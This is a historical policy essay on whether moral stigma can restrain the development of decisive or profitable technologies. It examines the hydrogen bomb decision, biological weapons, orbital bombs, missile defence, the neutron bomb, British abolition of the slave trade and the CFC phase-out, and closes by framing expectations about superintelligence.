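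This is a good objection to the committee's rhetoric, but the committee's position was not contradictory. A weapon can add little to one side's security and still make everyone less safe. The Soviet Union had only two or three cities large enough to need such a bomb, while the United States had many. Some of the American cities were ports, which a ship could reach with a bomb too large for any aircraft. Americans could reasonably have preferred that nobody have the weapon, but that required the Soviet Union to abstain too, and the majority had no plan for ensuring it.

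### The reply that prevailed

McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that did the same damage. He compared the hydrogen bomb with the raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, though his death toll for Hamburg was far too high. He also mocked the idea of relying on a "mere paper pledge" after the United States had spent three years demanding strict inspection. Even if a Soviet test could be detected, he saw little use in learning about the bomb if the United States was years behind.

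Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, made the realist case most plainly in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He thought it unwise to renounce any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up the bomb on moral grounds, or that the Kremlin would believe an American promise. He also thought that if the United States later changed its mind, the reversal might look like hostile intent.

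The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. They acknowledged moral objections but said that military considerations "decisively outweigh" them. Galison and Bernstein quote them as saying in January 1950 that it was folly to argue whether one weapon was more immoral than another, and that the "stigma of such immorality must rest upon the nation which initiates hostilities". The Chiefs were rejecting the idea that a weapon could carry a stigma, and Truman said their paper made a lot of sense.

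Truman's civilian advisers were divided. The memorandum *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949) records that three commissioners opposed building the bomb at that time and two favoured it if a secret approach to Moscow failed. David Lilienthal, the chairman, argued that building it would add nothing to American strength and would convince much of the world that the country had given up on peace. Henry Smyth, who also opposed it, noted that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. But Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had the most influence with Truman. After hearing Oppenheimer, he reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

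Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he directed the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. According to the New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

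The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review that Truman ordered the same day, discusses whether a programme to find out if the bomb would work would prejudge the later decisions on whether to stockpile it and when to use it. The advisers who recommended going ahead expected that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to stockpile. A stigma on building a weapon is meant to avoid this problem, since possession is much harder to refuse once the weapon exists.

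### What decided it

In terms of the earlier two-state example, the dispute was mostly about L, the loss a state suffers if only its rival builds. The committee thought L was small because atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, while the Joint Chiefs thought it was intolerably large. Nobody on the winning side expected the Soviet Union to abstain, and with a large L and a distrusted rival, even severe condemnation would not have been enough to deter building.

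Fermi and Rabi had the most promising answer, because their pledge, like mutual restraint in the example, relied on each side seeing the other's progress and matching it. McMahon replied that the United States couldn't catch up in time. They therefore disagreed about a factual question, how long a head start would last, which neither side could settle in 1949.

The stigma also had little time to develop. The debate lasted about four months, and for the first few weeks only officials and their advisers knew of it. When news leaked in November, Truman barred government employees and advisers from speaking about it publicly. Many opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat. The one opinion poll from those weeks only partly supports this view. It found 73% for developing the bomb and 18% against, but about half of those asked wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close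 to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

Later evidence doesn't settle whether the committee was right. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller design in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically sound and that the United States could have waited and still caught up without danger. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. Both may be right, in which case restraint would have been safe for the United States but would have delayed the hydrogen bomb by a few years at most.

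The committee's attempt is the nearest precedent for a stigma on building superintelligence. Its task was easier in two ways, because its members could tell the public that the bomb had no known civilian use, and because a country couldn't finish one without a test that others would probably notice. It was harder in another way, because their government already had an enemy whose scientists it believed to be close behind.

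After Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, its opponents tried to limit its use. In February 1950 twelve prominent physicists, including Hans Bethe, asked the United States to promise never to use it first. Condemnation affected some individuals. Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation to work on the bomb, and the chemist Harold Urey, who had publicly supported it, soon avoided the subject because he didn't want people to call him its father. But the work continued, and officials punished opposition to it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. By then Teller had obtained a second weapons laboratory to develop it.

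## Have states given up weapons they thought could be decisive?

After 1950 the superpowers renounced or limited some weapons that had once looked almost as fearsome as the hydrogen bomb. Four of them could count against the claim that states don't give up weapons they think could be decisive: biological weapons, nuclear bombs in orbit, defences against ballistic missiles, and the neutron bomb. Whether each one does depends on what officials thought the weapon was worth, whether they held back because of stigma or interest, whether rivals could check on each other, and how long the restraint lasted.

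### Biological weapons

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, and by the 1960s its scientists had good reason to think the weapons would work. In 1965 American aircraft released the bacteria that cause Q fever and tularemia over the Pacific near Johnston Atoll, to see whether they would infect monkeys caged on boats downwind. Testers also rehearsed attacks on American cities with substitutes they thought harmless. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin describing testers dropping light bulbs full of mock agents in the New York subway and spraying more from briefcases at a Washington airport.

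The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret review for President Nixon's advisers, reported that a small amount of biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But the United States had done little to develop this capability. It had eight aircraft sprayers, no missiles for delivering germs and no large stock of dried agent. Its biological programme cost about $36 million a year, compared with $172 million for chemical weapons.

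The government spent so little because germs could kill a great many people without helping an army to win. They take days to make anyone ill, which is too slow for soldiers who need quick results, and the disease may spread beyond the target. In an October 1969 summary, National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They reasoned that nuclear weapons would probably make germs redundant in an all-out war. If an enemy attacked secretly with germs, the United States might never learn who had done it, and a reply in kind would come too late. The only possible advantage they saw was in being the first to use germs that cause temporary illness, against a "third world" enemy with no defences and no means of striking back.

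Some officers valued the weapons more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the only body that might have wanted to keep the full programme. Someone added "except JCS" by hand to the statement that all agencies supported purely defensive research. In 1964 a retired head of the army's biological programme had claimed that spraying the Soviet Union with brucellosis, a disease that causes long fevers, could stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. He evidently thought the weapon might be decisive, but the officials who made the decision did not.

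Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was Nixon's science adviser by 1969. That October he urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to have the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. This time the president took DuBridge's advice, probably because he had to give up much less.

Stigma did play a part in the decision. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had already made the subject embarrassing. The State Department's guide to the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, includes a letter in which Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if American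 policy remained unsettled. The staff of the National Security Council called the political consequences of a full biological capability "unacceptable", but they weighed them against a military benefit they thought was close to zero. In terms of the earlier two-state example, V and L are both tiny here, so even a mild stigma is enough.

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he limited American work to defensive research. His speechwriter William Safire recalled that Nixon was blunter in private, saying that if anyone used germs on the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger ordered a yearly review of the remaining research.

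Some historians suspect another motive. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book about the programme, Jonathan Tucker suggests that American planners feared hostile poor countries would use germs as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. By his account, the field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and Nixon renounced them partly to mislead other governments into thinking they weren't worth the effort.

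The secret review lends this some support, since officials warned in it that a country with limited industry could acquire a crude capability cheaply. But staff also wrote that they saw no clear use for biological weapons, and they did so in a top secret paper for their colleagues, with no foreign audience to mislead. Both explanations may be true, since the United States had little use for biological weapons itself and a strong interest in weaker states not having them.

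Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped together two separate programmes. Separating them let the government renounce biological weapons while keeping about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fell between the two categories, and Nixon's statement had not mentioned them. The military had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. After members of Congress pointed out the omission, Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970. Political pressure seems to have widened the ban, though the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins was worth further research.

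More than a hundred countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Its members may not develop, make or store biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as civilian research, and it later prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons. In 1979 a military plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992, after scientists from the programme had begun to defect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

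Wampler thinks that Soviet leaders may have continued their biological weapons programme because they suspected the Americans had never stopped theirs. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the CIA kept a small store of anthrax, smallpox and other agents in violation of Nixon's order. A Senate committee exposed the store in 1975. Biopreparat already existed by then, so the exposure can't have started the programme, but it may have helped to sustain it.

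These documents also help explain why governments signed a ban they couldn't check, a question the theory of monitoring left open. American officials expected a cheating rival to gain little, because nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack anyway. Later attempts to add inspections failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol for monitoring compliance, saying it doubted the treaty could be verified and feared the protocol would expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets.

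The United States has largely kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, but it had considered them nearly useless to itself. The Soviet government valued them more and cheated, so both governments acted as a realist would have predicted.

### Nuclear bombs in orbit

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Three months later Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, told his colleagues that "control of space means control of the world". He imagined that whoever controlled space could cause droughts and floods and move the Gulf Stream.

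Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the US Air Force wanted a missile base on the Moon. The Soviets would have to launch an attack on the base more than two days before attacking the United States, which would give warning. If they struck the United States alone, the base could still retaliate. Many people also feared orbiting bombs that could fall on any city with almost no notice.

If Johnson was right, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a strong counterexample. It bans its members from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and neither is known to have put such a weapon into orbit since.

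By the time they signed, American defence officials no longer thought the weapon was very useful. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so a single bomb would pass near a given target only a few times a day. It would also need a rocket to bring it down, and it would be hard to repair. A missile in an underground silo could be launched at any time and reach the same target in about half an hour, and it was cheaper and more accurate. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In October 1963, more than three years before the treaty, the UN General Assembly called on all states not to do so.

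The superpowers also left every use of space they valued out of the ban. Long-range missiles could still pass through space on the way to their targets, and both countries could keep using satellites to photograph each other. American officials particularly wanted the world to accept those satellites because they were the best source of information about Soviet missiles.

The Soviet Union soon came close to breaking the treaty. In November 1967, weeks after it came into force, the American defence secretary announced that the Soviets were testing a missile that could enter a low orbit and come down before completing it. The missile could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. He said that it did not violate the treaty, because it would not complete an orbit and the tests probably carried no warhead. The Soviets deployed 18 of these missiles and retired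 them in the early 1980s, after the unratified SALT II agreement of 1979 banned them.

Compliance with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is hard to check, since other countries can track a satellite but can't easily tell what is inside it. The Joint Chiefs told the Senate that this worried them, but they supported the treaty. The risk was acceptable because a hidden bomb in orbit would have added little to the thousands of warheads already on missiles.

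The superpowers banned orbital bombs because they shared an interest in avoiding a race for an inferior weapon, not out of horror, which drove campaigns against gas and landmines. The idea of space as a peaceful realm made the Outer Space Treaty attractive, and each superpower preferred not to have the other's bombs passing over its cities. Nobody had fielded orbital bombs, which probably made them easier to renounce.

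The value of nuclear weapons in orbit may be rising again. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon, apparently to destroy other satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on placing such weapons in orbit. Armies and economies rely on satellites far more than they did in 1967, so this may be the hardest test the Outer Space Treaty has faced.

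### Missile defence

A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack others without much fear of retaliation. A defensive system could therefore bring a decisive strategic advantage, so many American experts in the 1960s thought it more dangerous than another bomber. If both sides feared losing their ability to retaliate, each would be tempted to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire first.

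President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted a treaty to prevent this. Nixon had campaigned on restoring American superiority and wanted some kind of missile defence system. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, considered missile defence an American strength because they believed the country's lead in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a system far better than anything the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the country.

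Their confidence was mostly about the future. According to the National Security Council (1969) minutes for 5 March, Packard himself saw "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Safeguard could offer only a limited defence against a Soviet attack, and the Soviets could respond by adding warheads and decoys. Still, some of the people in charge believed missile defence would one day bring a major advantage. Officials did not believe this about germ weapons or orbital bombs.

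Congress stopped them. Many scientists and members of the public opposed the system as wasteful and destabilising, and in August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they wouldn't get their twelve sites, so they supported a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to the small number of sites Congress would let the United States build.

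Nixon and Kissinger changed their minds when senators seemed more willing to pay for sites protecting missile fields. In 1971 the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Later it wanted thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets stayed at one base around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two bases, and the parties later cut the limit to one.

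Public condemnation therefore affected the outcome by making Congress less likely to fund an American system. Officials who wanted one then sought limits on the Soviet system. Their enthusiasm for the treaty changed with what they expected Congress to fund, which is strong evidence that they were acting from interest. Others in the government, led by the secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency, thought missile defence was dangerous whoever had it and wanted a complete ban.

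Maurer argues that the treaty satisfied both groups because opponents of missile defence got limits at once, while its supporters kept the chance to build a better system later. The treaty permitted research, and it let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The Soviets and the American opponents of missile defence had thought this clause unnecessary, but Pentagon and White House officials insisted on it.

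Those officials also accepted harder monitoring to keep their options open. A total ban would have been easier to check, since any test would have been a violation. Because the treaty allowed some testing, negotiators had to write detailed rules about the power of radars and the kinds of missile each side could test. When someone at a National Security Council meeting asked whether an adversary could neutralise America's means of verification, CIA director Richard Helms replied, "Sure, very easily." In practice the monitoring worked fairly well. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

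The United States completed only one Safeguard missile defence base, in North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted to close it within days of its becoming fully operational in October 1975. This suggests that the defences limited by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were worth little at the time. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, revived hopes of a much stronger defence, and his officials argued that the treaty allowed some tests of new technology. But the technology wasn't ready, and the treaty survived.

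By the late 1990s supporters of missile defence thought the technology had matured, and pointed to new threats from smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. Russia refused to relax the limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty the following June. Russia protested but did little to punish the withdrawal.

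The treaty held for thirty years, longer than many bans on less important weapons. It ended much as Laird and Packard would have wished, when the United States thought it could gain by leaving. The treaty shows that governments may accept limits on a potentially decisive weapon while the technology is immature, but not that they will keep those limits once it works.

### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. Neutrons pass through armour, so a one-kiloton warhead could kill or disable tank crews over roughly the same area as an ordinary warhead ten times as powerful. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks than NATO in central Europe, and NATO would probably have had to fight them on West German soil. American officers wanted a weapon that could stop the tanks without destroying so many German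 towns.

The neutron bomb got little public attention until June 1977, when the Washington Post reported that the US government planned to build it. Critics described it as a bomb that kills people and leaves buildings standing. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a perversion of thinking, and more than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it. The Soviet Union, whose tanks were its main target, also campaigned hard against it.

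The stigma was partly about the weapon's image. The United States already kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, most of which would have done more damage to the surrounding area. It had also put a warhead of the same general type on Sprint, one of the Safeguard interceptors, and that drew far less protest. The critics' more serious argument was that a nuclear weapon that did less damage would be easier to use and so might make nuclear war more likely. Supporters thought the same quality would make NATO's threats more believable and a war less likely.

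President Jimmy Carter disliked the neutron bomb and didn't want to build it unless European governments agreed in advance to accept it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept it only if another country on the continent did too. In April 1978 Carter deferred production, to the dismay of his advisers. According to his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter feared that people would remember his administration for introducing a bomb that killed people and left buildings intact.

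Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb is the clearest effect of stigma among the four weapons. His officials still thought the bomb useful, and nothing about its performance had changed. But he had not renounced it. He said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint, and he allowed work to continue on the missile and artillery shell that could carry it. There was no agreement to verify, and a verifiable one would have been hard to write because a neutron warhead looks much like any other from the outside.

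In August 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered full production of neutron warheads. The United States built hundreds but stored them at home because of opposition in Europe, so the stigma still limited where they could be deployed. This made them less useful militarily, since they would have been needed in Germany within days of an invasion. The United States retired them after the Cold War, when there was no longer a Soviet tank army to stop.

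Nobody thought the neutron bomb would give its owner dominance. It would have improved NATO's chances in one kind of battle, and NATO had other nuclear weapons for the same purpose. Stigma delayed the weapon for about three years, until a president who worried less about the condemnation took office, and kept it out of Europe.

### How the four cases rate

In a strong counterexample, leaders would have believed that a weapon could be decisive, given it up largely because of stigma, and kept to that decision when the weapon still looked valuable. A partial counterexample meets some of these conditions. None of the four weapons meets all three.

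| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Failed | American officials thought germs added little to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union valued them more and secretly expanded its programme after signing the ban. |
| Nuclear bombs in orbit | Partial | Some leaders in the late 1950s thought space would be decisive, and the ban appears to have held. But American officials had come to prefer missiles on the ground before they signed. |
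| Missile defence | Partial | Some officials expected a major advantage and still accepted limits for thirty years. They did so mainly from interest, and the United States left when the technology looked ready. |
| Neutron bomb | Failed | Stigma delayed a weapon that officers wanted, but they did not think it decisive, and Reagan built it three years later. |

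## Has moral condemnation ever ended a highly profitable practice?

Superintelligence promises wealth as well as power, so a taboo on building it would have to overcome the profit motive. The counterpart to the uselessness claim is that societies successfully condemn a profitable practice only after it has stopped paying. Historians have argued for eighty years about whether this was true of Britain's slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Britain had a great deal to lose. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that British ships carried 52% of the Africans taken across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar.

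### Was the trade already failing?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the classic economic answer in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies began an irreversible decline during the American War of Independence. Their soil was poor, their planters were in debt, and they survived on trade laws that reserved the British market for them and encouraged them to grow too much sugar. British industry was turning towards free trade and no longer needed the colonies. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought economics had decided the outcome, writing that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition" (quoted in the New York Review of Books).

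Drescher (1977) replied to Williams in *Econocide*, whose title means economic suicide, using the same kind of evidence, British trade statistics. Trade with the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s, and its share of all British overseas trade peaked at about 21% in 1803–07. The long decline began only after Parliament had cut off the supply of African labour, so Williams seemed to have cause and effect the wrong way round.

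Expectations before the ban also favour Drescher. Britain had recently captured Trinidad and Demerara, which had plenty of uncultivated land. Drescher recounts in *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade* that in 1802 George Canning, a future prime minister, warned the House of Commons that Trinidad had almost as much unused sugar land as Jamaica. Jamaica had imported nearly 700,000 Africans over a century to reach a slave population of 250,000, and Trinidad had only 10,000. Shortly before abolition, William Wilberforce, the movement's leader in Parliament, told his constituents that most established planters sincerely expected abolition to reduce their profits. His remark carries some weight because abolitionists usually played down the cost of their policy.

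*Does Decline Make Sense?* (Ryden 2001) now makes the best case for Williams. Williams and Drescher had both used London sugar prices, which included the high cost of wartime shipping and rose with wartime inflation. Ryden instead took prices from Jamaican plantation accounts, adjusted them for inflation, and found that the real price of sugar fell by more than 40% between 1795 and 1807. His prices come mostly from one parish, and he measures the fall from a peak that followed the slave revolution in Haiti, until then a major rival producer. But planters did complain of a crisis, and they could have been earning less on each barrel even though, as Ryden accepts, the volume of trade was at its height in 1807.

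Barbara Solow cited Ryden's later work in a 2012 letter to the New York Review of Books, arguing that London warehouses were full of sugar nobody would buy and that planters were begging Parliament for help. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, replied that the leading authorities, including the Marxist Robin Blackburn, had rejected Williams's account of decline. He pointed out that the slump Ryden described lasted only from the late 1790s to 1807. He also cited Drescher's finding that in 1806–07 Britain supplied a larger share of the Atlantic market for sugar and coffee than ever before.

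A slump of a few years can't easily explain a permanent ban. Planters with too much sugar might have wanted a pause in slave imports, or a limit on imports to the new colonies, but they had no reason to want a ban that left their competitors free to keep buying slaves. Ryden's evidence may explain why the planters were politically weak in 1807 better than it explains why Parliament acted.

Later events also suggest that slavery still had a commercial future. Over the next 35 years sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Cuba imported about seventeen times as many slaves a year as Trinidad and Demerara received between 1808 and 1833.

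Economic motives may still have contributed indirectly. David Eltis, another historian of the trade, also thinks abolition went against Britain's economic interest, but he links the change in attitudes to capitalism. By the late eighteenth century, employers were learning that people would work for wages if they wanted things to buy, so forcing them to work seemed less necessary. Solow suggests that abolition was a convenient cause for the new industrial classes, who had no vote and wanted to show their strength. Both arguments could hold even if the slave trade was profitable.

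The case proves only so much, however, because Britain could afford to give up this highly profitable business. Eltis and Engerman (2000) conclude in *The Importance of Slavery and the Slave Trade to Industrializing Britain* that sugar and the slave trade were not especially large parts of the British economy. Kaufmann and Pape put West Indian sugar at about 4% of national income.

### What Britain paid

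Kaufmann and Pape looked for cases in which a state acted on a moral principle and, on balance, harmed its own citizens' material interests. They think Britain's campaign against the slave trade was the most expensive such case in modern history. They estimate that it cost 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 and that about 5,000 British people died in it, mostly from disease.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
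|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95%, more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give, so some of them may overlap. Most of the cost is business that Britain would supposedly have kept, which nobody can measure exactly. The last three items, which fell on the government, come to only 0.22%, about what rich countries gave in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. But lost profit is the cost that matters when asking whether condemnation can end a profitable practice, and even half of the estimate would be large.

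Many people supported abolition knowing they would lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies, it promised their owners £20 million but gave the enslaved people nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the £20 million at about 5% of GDP, and officials expected to need a 4% rise in taxes for ten years to pay for it.

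The public did become unwilling to pay for one policy, the higher duties on foreign sugar that protected the British colonies after emancipation. These duties cost consumers at least £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament began to remove this protection, and Britons bought more of the cheaper sugar that slaves grew in Cuba and Brazil. Demand for slaves there rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa.

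### Why Parliament agreed

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* stresses this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. Kaufmann and Pape explain why the movement's core supporters acted. They were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the established Church or were breaking away from it. They saw slavery, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as parts of a wider corruption in England, and they feared that God would punish the whole country for it. Compared with that danger, losing some trade seemed unimportant.

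The abolitionists' organisation was new and very effective. They formed a national committee in 1787, and in 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population. Yet only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition. The planters and slave traders could count on a similar number, so the result depended on politicians who cared more about other things.

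Those politicians rejected abolition repeatedly between 1791 and 1805. The French Revolution made every reform look dangerous, and France's abolition of slavery made the British movement look worse. By 1806 the fear had faded and a new coalition government was in power. Conservatives wanted to seem responsive to the public, and abolition was a safer concession than giving more people the vote, because most of its costs fell overseas. Their opponents, the Whigs, favored reform and could get this one passed. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll each side votes for the other's favorite measure, but the committed abolitionists disagreed about everything else and could offer only the popularity of their cause.

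Drescher's account emphasises popular pressure, but a reviewer in the New York Review of Books complained that he had not shown how public opinion turned into law. That connection became more direct after the electoral reform of 1832. Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, which was usually more than the gap between the two main parties. In 1841 their allies helped bring down a government that wanted to lower the duties on slave-grown sugar. A study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reported by Marginal Revolution, found that ideology was the main reason members of Parliament voted to keep the naval patrols against slavers.

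Realism doesn't easily explain this, because it predicts that states will avoid losing wealth to their rivals for a moral cause. The usual constructivist account, in which activists spread a norm from country to country, doesn't fit well either. American Quakers had some influence early on, but links with French abolitionists damaged the British movement for years. Condemnation worked by making British politicians fear their own voters, while foreign opinion was mostly indifferent or hostile. Kaufmann and Pape admit that they built their theory from this one case, so it still needs testing on others.

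### Ending other countries' trade

Few countries willingly followed Britain in abolishing the slave trade, though British abolitionists had expected them to. Between 1811 and 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic each decade, and British credit and manufactured goods helped to pay for the trade. Several governments agreed to end it but refused to let the Royal Navy search their ships, and slavers switched flags to avoid being searched.

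Britain responded with bribes, treaties and force. At the campaign's peak, around 1850, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on patrol against slavers. Blackburn reports in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that the West African squadron seized 486 ships carrying 145,000 slaves between 1831 and 1865. Eltis estimates that without British pressure traders would have shipped about 290,000 more people, on top of the roughly 2.25 million who reached the Americas between 1811 and 1860. By that estimate, the campaign spared only about one in nine of the people who would otherwise have been shipped.

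Britain had more success coercing the countries that bought slaves. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its ban on slave imports that year. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure, and the Atlantic trade ended. Britain had to be more careful with stronger countries. In 1845 it suspended its agreement to search French ships after protests in France, and it backed down twice when the United States objected to searches of ships flying the American flag.

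### When condemnation beat profit

Societies can give up a practice that is still profitable, as Britain did when it abandoned the slave trade while its competitors continued. Unlike the countries that left the landmine treaty, Britain never went back, though several conditions helped it.

British abolitionists had an organised movement that lasted for decades and could change election results. They could also show the public the victims of slavery. They circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with its captives packed side by side, and later publicised the planters' violence after a revolt in Jamaica in 1831. Campaigners against superintelligence, like those against blinding lasers, have no such victims to show.

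Britain's naval power let it force weaker countries to stop trading slaves. It also made giving up the trade safe, since the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the main threat at sea. By stopping alone, Britain lost money (L in the two-state example), mainly to Cuba and Brazil, neither of which could threaten it. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be in a much worse position if it stopped alone.

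The trade also had few defenders. Slave owners in the United States were far richer and more powerful, and it took a civil war to defeat them, although many Americans condemned slavery as strongly as the British did. This suggests that the size of the interest at stake does matter, as realists would expect. The money now going into AI could create a similarly powerful group of defenders.

Twenty years passed between the founding of the national abolition committee and the ban on the British slave trade, and another sixty passed before the Atlantic trade ended.

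### When a substitute is available

Giving up a profitable product is much easier if companies can sell a replacement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted limits for years. But DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international controls in 1986, when it expected that it could develop replacements. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs, and they later strengthened it into an almost complete phase-out. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

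Public alarm about skin cancer helped to phase out CFCs, but companies and consumers had to give up very little. Sugar planters had no comparable replacement for slaves. After abolition, many freed workers refused plantation conditions, and the colonies' production costs rose. Less powerful AI might substitute for superintelligence by providing much of the expected wealth, but it would also have to satisfy governments that want an advantage over their rivals.

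## How decisive and how profitable is superintelligence expected to be?

Superintelligence is much harder to condemn because governments and investors expect a lot from it. Some of the people closest to the technology have especially high expectations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". For that to happen, AI would have to improve very quickly, armies would have to turn the improvement into working weapons, those weapons would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and rivals would have to fail to catch up. Sceptics doubt each of these steps.

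### What counts as decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to give an actor complete domination of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard rises over time, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

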